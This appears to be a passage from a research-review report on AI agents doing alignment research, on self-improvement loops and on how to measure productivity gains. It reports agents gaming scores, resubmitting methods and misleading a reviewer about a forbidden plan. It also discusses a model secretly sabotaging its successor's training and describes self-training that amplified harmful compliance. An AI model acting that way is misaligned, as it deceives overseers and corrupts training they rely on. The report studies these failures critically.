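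The fixes probably made the models worse at following instructions. Anthropic wrote in its summary that the fixes didn't degrade the models' capabilities, but scores on an instruction-following test fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The capability check couldn't reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points, and no single drop was large enough to fail it. If the training had no effect, ten independent runs would all get worse only about once in 1,000 times. The runs shared test questions and some of the models, so they weren't fully independent, but the pattern is still hard to attribute to chance. A company should check whether small changes go in the same direction across runs, as well as whether each run passes.

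### What the comparison with people can tell

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas. Each had up to eight hours, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven.

But the people submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The agents needed 6.4 hours on average to pass the best human idea, or about 20 or more attempts at their average rate. A fairer test would let people revise their ideas after each score, or would compare the human ideas with the agents' first attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat their test as a direct comparison either. They suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine the results.

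The costs make that division of labour attractive. Five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost about $960, excluding graphics chips. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200 at the study's pay rate.

In another comparison, 30 runs that started from a human idea ended with scores similar to those of 30 runs that didn't. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers.

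People's knowledge still mattered, because every run began with a review of published research. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on one published technique. In a single pair of runs, removing the review cut the share of the gap closed from 29% to 21%.

### Training a stronger model, and cheating

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. This time the agent could only create training data. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

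This is the closest the study comes to a system training its successor, and the result is impressive for so little data. But the agent had optimised its solution for the same Petri audit that produced the 65%. Anthropic calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production training, but that training must do much more than reduce these ten failures. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

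Chen and colleagues also monitored 1,601 runs from the main study and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a lucky score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent built training data to imitate a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some runs involved more than one kind of cheating. Only resubmitting unchanged methods worked, and none of the 39 runs became a reported result.

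The true number may be higher. The monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, and it relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, where they often stated their plans openly. Anthropic thinks it probably caught most of the cheating but warns that this might not hold for future models.

### Weak models that supervise strong ones

People may one day have to train models whose work they can't judge reliably. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on a small version of this problem, with a weak model in place of the people. The weak model labels examples, such as which of two chat replies is better, and a strong model learns from those imperfect labels. The aim is for the strong model to do as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

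The score is the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (S − W) ÷ (C − W),

where W is the weak model's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy after learning from it, and C is the strong model's accuracy after learning from correct labels. If W is 60% and C is 80%, a strong model that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days. The agents ran for 800 cumulative hours, and the computing and model use cost about $18,000. In the invented example, the researchers' result would correspond to an accuracy of 64.6% and the agents' to 79.4%.

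Before the agents started, the people chose the problem, the two models, the data and the score, and supplied working code for the existing methods. They also removed patterns from the data that would have revealed the answers, and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction to explore. Without those directions, the agents settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still recovered almost three times as much as the people had. The agents also did worse when given a detailed workflow.

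The agents could check their score on the test data as often as they liked, so the 97% is partly a result of selection. Transfer to other tasks is better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding worse.

The result did not transfer cleanly to production models. Wen and colleagues tried a method that had recovered 78% of the gap in the original experiment on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. This is a good reason not to assume that such methods will work at scale, but it is weak evidence that they can't, because the researchers tested only one idea and suspect that their way of getting judgements from the model was too simple.

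The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak model. In coding, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. The researchers detected and disqualified such entries, but they hadn't predicted any of these tricks. People's most important work in both studies may have been designing tests that were hard to exploit.

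### Could small faults compound?

Anthropic warns that rare misbehaviour in today's models could become more common and harder to understand as models build their successors. A simple model shows what this would require. Let mₙ be the share of tasks on which generation n misbehaves. Suppose training would multiply that share by r in the next generation, but people find and remove a share d of the problem. Then

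mₙ₊₁ = r × (1 − d) × mₙ.

If r is 1.5 and people remove half of the problem in each generation, a 1% rate falls to about 0.06% after ten generations. If they remove only a fifth, the rate rises to about 6%.

The argument therefore assumes that faults pass from one generation to the next, that training amplifies them, and that people remove too little. Each assumption could be false. A developer might train the next model mostly on data that the previous one didn't write or grade, or an unusual fault might fade because the new training doesn't reinforce it. But d could also fall if later models make mistakes that people find harder to recognise.

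Abdel Sadek and colleagues provide the best evidence that training can amplify a small change. They took a model that gave safe answers to 20 harmful requests and added a harmless remark, such as "Excellent", to each request. They then trained the model to answer the original requests as it would have answered them with the remark. The trained model produced the answers for the next round.

After repeated rounds, one model's compliance with a wide range of harmful requests rose from 26% to 94%, and another's from 31% to 97%. In a version where a simulated user praised the model's refusals, compliance rose from 31% to as much as 64%. The remark "Do not help with my request" didn't have this effect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the harmless remarks slightly changed the first few words of an answer and that repeated training amplified the change.

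In one model family, larger models deteriorated more, up to the largest one tested, which had 32 billion weights. Removing the harmful requests didn't fully solve the problem, because harmless requests could still cause it if a program had selected them for their likely effect. Randomly chosen harmless requests didn't cause it.

This result is clear evidence of compounding within one model and a strong argument against unattended self-training. It is weaker evidence that the same would happen across generations of models that developers build separately and test carefully. The researchers reported the round with the most harmful behaviour, after excluding models that had begun to produce nonsense. No safety check interrupted the process, though testing with even a modest set of harmful requests would have revealed the rise early.

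*SAHOO* (2026) proposes measuring such drift after each cycle, with limits based on earlier measurements. This would help with known kinds of drift but not with drift that nobody measures. If the model was already faulty when the limits were set, its faulty behaviour might also fall within them.

### When one generation vouches for the next

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler way this can fail. In the plan it examines, each generation of agents helps produce the evidence that the next is safe. People start with an agent that isn't secretly pursuing its own aims, make each generation only slightly more capable than the last, and gradually hand over more of the research.

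Even if no agent sabotages the work, the evidence may be wrong in ways that people don't notice. Training rewards agents for research that looks right to reviewers, so the remaining mistakes are likely to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested.

Combining many studies can make the problem worse. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if they share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all ten miss the model when the assumption is false, the chance is at least 10%. Adding more studies that fail in the same way won't reduce it below 10%.

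In ordinary research, later experiments often correct such errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on this, because a company may release a dangerous model before anyone discovers the mistake. Their argument applies most clearly to very capable models. With a gradual rollout and good backups, a company can still learn from many of the failures of today's coding agents.

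### The case that AI help reduces the risk

The opposing argument is that agents may improve alignment faster than they add faults. In the simple model, they would raise d by finding more problems, or lower r by inventing better training. Anthropic considers this possible and suggests that models might find solutions that people haven't.

The studies by Chen and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues support this argument for cases where people can measure success well. Chen and colleagues' results also show that self-training doesn't have to make a model less safe. About three-quarters of the agents' methods used the target model's own answers, yet the best methods reduced the failures. This training differed in that it aimed at better behaviour and an outside evaluator checked every attempt.

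Neither study shows that agents can fix a failure that nobody has a test for. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and add that alignment could improve more slowly than ability. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each idea took half an hour to train, but some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days.

It is not yet clear which effect is larger, and it may differ between failures. AI help probably already reduces the risk of sycophancy and jailbreaks, which people can test for. Failures that people can't yet measure could get worse even as safety scores rise. To look for this, a company could have people who don't work with the agents design new tests for each generation, then run those tests on the older models too.

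### Asking a model about its own guidelines

A system that helps write its own training rules influences how its later versions behave, and its existing tendencies may bias the rules it proposes. If training has led a model to give cautious answers, for example, it may also favour rules that reward caution, even if it has no feelings or wish to survive.

Developers can still learn something by asking a system for its views. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants Claude to have, and lists "several Claude models" among its authors. Anthropic also asked Claude models for feedback on the document and made some changes in response. Anthropic says it uses the document at several stages of training. According to Fortune (2026), one of these is the self-critique described above.

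A model may find that two rules in its guidelines conflict, or that a rule gives a bad result in an unusual case. People can check such a case themselves, so it is useful whether or not they trust the model. The model's approval of the guidelines is much less useful, because training on them may have produced that approval.

Suppose half of a set of proposed rules are good, and the model approves 95% of the good ones and 85% of the bad ones. Its approval raises the chance that a rule is good from 50% to only 53%, while its objection lowers that chance to 25%. An objection is therefore a good reason to look at a rule again, but if people rejected every rule the model opposed, a quarter of the rejected rules would be good.

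A developer can get more from the exercise by asking several versions of the model in separate conversations, including one that hasn't been trained on the guidelines. The developer should also vary the wording of the question, since small changes in a prompt can change a model's account of itself. If all the versions raise the same concrete problem, it deserves attention, although models from one family may share a mistake.

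### Objecting openly and influencing training in secret

Suppose the company wants to train the coding agent to delete temporary files without asking, and the agent predicts that customers will lose data. The agent could say so, give an example and decline to write the training examples. It could instead pretend to cooperate while writing poor examples or giving high grades to answers that keep the old behaviour. The agent opposes the change in both cases, but people know about its opposition and keep control of the decision only in the first.

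Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may disagree through legitimate channels but should not influence the training of any AI model, including itself, in ways that the people responsible have forbidden or would forbid. eWeek's *Anthropic Offers Moral AI Solution With 'Claude's Constitution'* notes that Claude may refuse harmful requests even from Anthropic. thezvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage that asks Claude to act as a "transparent conscientious objector" and not to present deliberately weak work as its best.

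The main reason for forbidding secret influence is that training is imperfect. A model may have mistaken values without any sign of it in its own reasoning, and people need to be able to correct them. If the coding agent objects openly, the company can reconsider in case the agent is right about the temporary files, and can still train it if the agent is wrong. Secret influence takes away the company's chance to correct a mistaken agent, and people can't allow it only for models with good values while they have no reliable way to tell which models those are.

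Secret influence also makes the results of the training run misleading. If the new agent still asks before deleting files, the engineer may conclude that the method doesn't work, when the problem was bad examples. She may then make the next round of training stronger, with effects that neither she nor the agent expected.

A drawback of the rule is that an honest objection may not stop a developer who is determined to train a model to do harm, while sabotage might. The model asked to help can still refuse, but someone else may write the examples. Preventing that harm has to depend on other people, such as colleagues who can block a training run, outside evaluators and regulators. For now this seems better than relying on a model to judge when deception is justified, but it works only to the extent that those people have the power to intervene.

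Open refusal needs limits too. If thousands of agents do most of a company's training work and all refuse the same task, they may effectively have a veto. The company should therefore stay able to make important training changes without them.

The boundary is also unclear whenever a system may choose training data, because every choice influences the result. The company has to specify the purpose of the choice. An agent asked to select examples of careful file editing may reject bad examples and explain why, but it shouldn't use the task to make its successor more likely to keep its notes, its permissions or its view of temporary files. The eight attempts to mislead the reviewer in Chen and colleagues' study crossed this boundary, even though those agents were apparently trying to get a higher score, not to preserve their own values.

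## Measuring what the practice gains and costs

Tests, reviews and staged rollouts take time, so a company that runs a self-improvement loop will want to know what it gets in return. Even if its engineers merge three times as much code after a year, they may not be fixing customers' bugs any sooner, because much of the extra code could be clean-up or repairs to earlier patches.

Published claims about the gains from AI rely on at least four different measures, and a large rise in one can accompany a small rise in another.

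| Measure | Example for the coding agent's company | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Code written | Lines merged into the scaffold | The same repair can take 14 lines or 140 |
| Tasks finished | Faults that the agent repaired | Some of the faults may have bothered nobody |
| Working products released | New versions of the agent | Customers may not use what is new |
| Faster progress in AI | How soon the next model reaches a given ability | More computing power can also bring that date forward |

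### Code written and tasks finished

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The true share may be higher, because Anthropic can't trace every line Claude wrote, and some of the remaining lines came from ordinary code generators. But the share of lines is a poor measure of the effort saved, because an engineer may spend an hour specifying and checking a 500-line change without writing any of it.

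The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, cites an earlier trial in which open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers had less practice with AI than Anthropic's staff, so the trial doesn't suggest that Anthropic's gains are negative, but it is a good reason to check self-reported gains against other measures.

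Counting finished tasks avoids some of these problems. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of software errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The drop in errors is a real benefit, but the four-year estimate is a poor measure of its value because Anthropic would probably never have paid anyone to do this work.

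Anthropic's most dramatic figure comes from a test it repeats with every new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The set-up is the same each time, so the models can be usefully compared, but the figure of 52 depends on how slow the code was to begin with. Anthropic warns against reading the figure as a speed-up of real training.

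In May 2026, Claude Code succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended problems that staff gave it, up 50 percentage points in six months. These problems are closer to ordinary work than the training-code task is. However, another Claude judged the sessions, and staff may have changed the kinds of problems they handed over.

### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the research

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which 60 go to work that AI makes eight times faster. Those 60 hours shrink to 7.5, but the other 40 stay the same, so the project now takes 47.5 hours. The formula used earlier for the pace of AI progress also gives the speed-up here, with a = 60% and s = 8:

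1 ÷ (1 − a + a/s) = 1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6/8) = 2.1.

Engineers call this *Amdahl's law*. Even if the 60 hours fell to zero, the project would be only 2.5 times faster. If the extra code adds ten hours of review, the speedup drops from 2.1 times to about 1.7 times.

Amdahl's law assumes that each project needs a fixed amount of code. On that assumption, if Anthropic's researchers used to spend half their time coding, their other work would limit them to twice as many projects, and so to twice as much code. Since they merged eight times as much, they would have to be writing more code for each project, and the question is what the extra code is worth.

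In July 2026, Kwa estimated this with a standard economic model:

U = M^β = 8^0.5 = 2.8.

M is the growth in code, β is the share of time a researcher spent coding before AI, and U is the growth in the researcher's useful output. In this model, each doubling of code raises output by about 41% if the researcher does the same amount of other work.

The estimate hardly depends on how well code can replace other work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers will spend less time coding, so AI must have sped up coding a great deal to produce eight times as much, which frees a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good replacement, researchers will spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up explains the same eightfold rise. Kwa gets between 2.75 and 2.91 across the range he finds plausible. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls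 to between 2.3 and 2.7. His central guess is about 2.5.

The assumed share of coding time matters much more. Kwa uses 50% throughout but says he is unsure of it. The same formula gives 1.9 with a share of 30% and 4.3 with 70%.

AI may also write more lines to do the same thing. In the METR trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Using a middle value of 1.83 lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2. Researchers may also write code that is barely useful because it is now easy or fun to write. On the other hand, he assumes that AI helps only with coding, which probably makes the estimate too low. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and only Claude has checked his mathematics.

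### From code to released software

The best evidence on whether extra code becomes software that people use comes from outside the AI laboratories. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studies more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It measures the effect of adopting three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

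| What they counted | Output with all three kinds of tool, where 1 means no change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files edited | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A company that reported only lines of code would claim a gain of more than 1,600%, while one that counted releases would claim 30%.

The comparison group makes these figures more credible than a simple before-and-after count. Many developers who appear not to use AI now use it privately, so Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a similar developer from the same week one year earlier. They also required both to be active on the adoption date, because people often take up a new tool when they are about to do a lot of work anyway. They report that the method showed no false effects when they tested it on coding tools without AI.

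They then looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software. New apps became more common overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any marketplace. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. The extra apps may be worse, or people may need more time to discover them, and the data can't separate these explanations.

Demirer and colleagues think that human work at each stage, such as review, limits the gains from the previous stage. Their estimate implies that code substitutes very poorly for that work. If a stage relied equally on code and human effort, an unlimited supply of code would raise its output by only about 26%.

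This seems to conflict with Kwa, who rules out such strong dependence at Anthropic because coding would have to have become more than 23 times faster. The two studies looked at different kinds of work, so both could be right. But Kwa assumes that researchers write extra code only when it is worth their time. If much of Anthropic's code is of little use, the company could look more like the developers on GitHub. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing how much of its new code is still in use after, say, three months.

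The GitHub figures are also of limited use to a company that maintains its own agent, because they don't cover most internal software and measure quality only indirectly. A repair to a scaffold may never appear as a release. The nearest equivalent to a release is a patch that customers' jobs still rely on months later and that has kept the failure rate down.

### Whether AI progress itself is faster

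AI progress depends on computing power as well as researchers' output, so researchers who produce 2.8 times as much speed it up by less than 2.8 times. Using one estimate of how the two combine, Kwa calculates an overall speed-up of about 1.8 times. Doubling the speed of progress would require researchers to produce about 3.5 times as much.

In April 2026, Anthropic said it was well short of a sustained, AI-driven doubling of its pace. In July, it judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration. Its September assessment still found no sustained doubling, although the estimated speed-up had reached at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

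An outside assessment by METR in November gave a higher figure. It found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). thezvi writes that the plausible range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. The estimate includes unreleased models, and the acceleration is harder to see without them.

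METR's figure and Anthropic's threshold measure slightly different things. Suppose ability used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 20, with AI responsible for 6 of the extra 10. The pace has doubled, but AI alone would have raised it only to 16. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless thinks Anthropic has probably crossed its threshold.

Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report. ETV Bharat reports that McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement for one of the most important numbers in the field.

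### What OpenAI's index can show

The self-improvement index on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% measures how well a model does research tasks in tests. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists scores on four evaluations alongside the index. Terra and Luna are smaller models in the same family.

| Evaluation | Sol | Terra | Luna | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faults in research systems | 68.3% | 67.8% | 50.8% | 50.0% |
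| KernelGen, writing fast programs for graphics chips | 61.1% | 49.2% | 22.4% | 29.3% |
| NanoGPT, improving the training of a small model | 9.7% | 14.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| PostTrainBench Lite, further training of an existing model | 50.3% | 51.5% | 29.6% | 38.8% |
| Published index | 57.9% | 56.3% | 41.9% | 41.7% |

The index isn't a simple average of these scores, which would be 47.3% for Sol. No other set of fixed weights reproduces it for all four models either. Luna, for example, does worse than GPT-5.5 on three evaluations and barely better on the fourth, yet has a slightly higher index. OpenAI must be including other tests or rescaling the scores, and it hasn't explained which.

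Without the tasks and weights, a reader can't tell whether a 16-point rise reflects better research or much better performance on one heavily weighted test, and outsiders can't run the index on a rival's model. The separate scores are more informative because they show that Sol is good at finding faults but poor at improving the training of a small model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also states that none of the three models reaches the company's High threshold for self-improvement.

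### Whether the loop could sustain itself

AI can speed up research for years without starting a process that keeps accelerating by itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would go on accelerating even if developers stopped adding researchers and chips. Their condition is

r × e × c > 1.

Here r compares the growth in the efficiency of AI algorithms with the growth in research effort, e is how much each extra point of model ability adds to research effort, and c is how much ability rises as algorithms become more efficient. Ability is a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

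They estimate that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. To keep the loop going, each doubling of efficiency therefore has to double research effort. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index (c is about 6.5), so each point has to raise research effort by about 15%.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. If Anthropic's staff really became four times as productive over that period, their productivity rose about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself, though they think the return is rising.

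The conclusion depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Another estimate the economists cite is that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, not three. Changing that input alone lowers the required gain to about 7% per point, below the actual 9%. But the fourfold gain is probably too high, and using Kwa's 2.5 instead lowers the actual gain to about 6%. If research effort has grown faster than they assume, the required gain goes back up. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

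An acceleration could also be short or narrow. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast, however good the agent is. AI might become much better at problems with a clear score while improving slowly at choosing research directions or doing ordinary work.

### Counting the costs

The company pays for the compute used in every draft and test, including those for patches it doesn't adopt. At the list price of GPT-5.6 Sol, a job that reads 200,000 tokens and writes 10,000 costs $1.30. A full test that runs 200 such jobs on both the old and new versions costs $520. Suppose the agent drafts 20 patches for $1.30 each, ten go through the full test, people review eight for $60 each, and the company adopts five. Each adopted patch then costs about $1,140.

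OpenAI reports that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. It doesn't give the share, so the rise could have been from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what laboratories spend on running models for research.

The best figures on review time still come from the company where pull requests tripled and the number of reviewers grew by half. A team that saves ten hours of coding but adds six hours of checking has saved four hours, which it can know only if it records both.

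The evidence on defects that reach users is weaker, because the slightly lower share of reverts at that company could still mean more faults in total. For example, if a company goes from 100 changes with a 4% fault rate to 300 changes with a 3% fault rate, nine faults reach users instead of four. Anthropic's account of its faster coding doesn't include the rate of defects that reached users before and after the speedup.

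People may also stop understanding the systems they run. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Another hadn't written any code for about five months. Kwa points out that if coding becomes fast enough, researchers may no longer have time to read the code at all. These warnings are plausible, but Anthropic doesn't report how common such experiences are or whether they make repairs take longer. A company can test its engineers' understanding by planting a fault in a copy of a system and timing how long the engineer responsible for that system takes to find it without AI.

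### What a team should record

A team should start recording hours and fault rates at least a few months before it adopts the loop, because it can't reliably reconstruct them afterwards. It should also keep its definitions fixed, so that "repaired" doesn't gradually come to mean "merged".

| What to record | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Useful repairs | Faults that stay fixed for 90 days, weighted by how many customers they affected |
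| Speed | Time from the first report to a working release, including waits for review |
| People's time | Hours spent specifying, checking and correcting work, sampled during the week instead of recalled at the end of a quarter |
| Compute | Spending on all drafts, tests and monitoring, divided by the number of useful repairs |
| Defects that reach users | Faults per month and per 100 changes, by severity |
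| Understanding | The share of planted faults that engineers can find within an hour without AI |
| Better self-improvement | Repairs by the old and new versions of the agent on the same fresh faults with the same budget |

The team also needs a comparison group, because other things will change too. Suppose teams that adopt the loop go from 40 useful repairs a month to 60, while teams without it go from 40 to 50 because everyone gets a better model. The loop then accounts for ten of the 20 extra repairs.

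A company with many teams can draw lots to decide which start using the maintenance loop now and which start in six months. Both groups can keep their usual tools, since the trial tests only the loop. This matters because developers may resist working without AI, which METR found made a new randomised trial of AI tools impractical. A company with one team can instead toss a coin for each new fault, sending it either to the loop or to an engineer who works as before.

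The two groups should have separate reviewers, or at least reserved review time. If the loop's patches fill a shared queue, they will slow down the comparison group's repairs too, which will make the loop look better by comparison.
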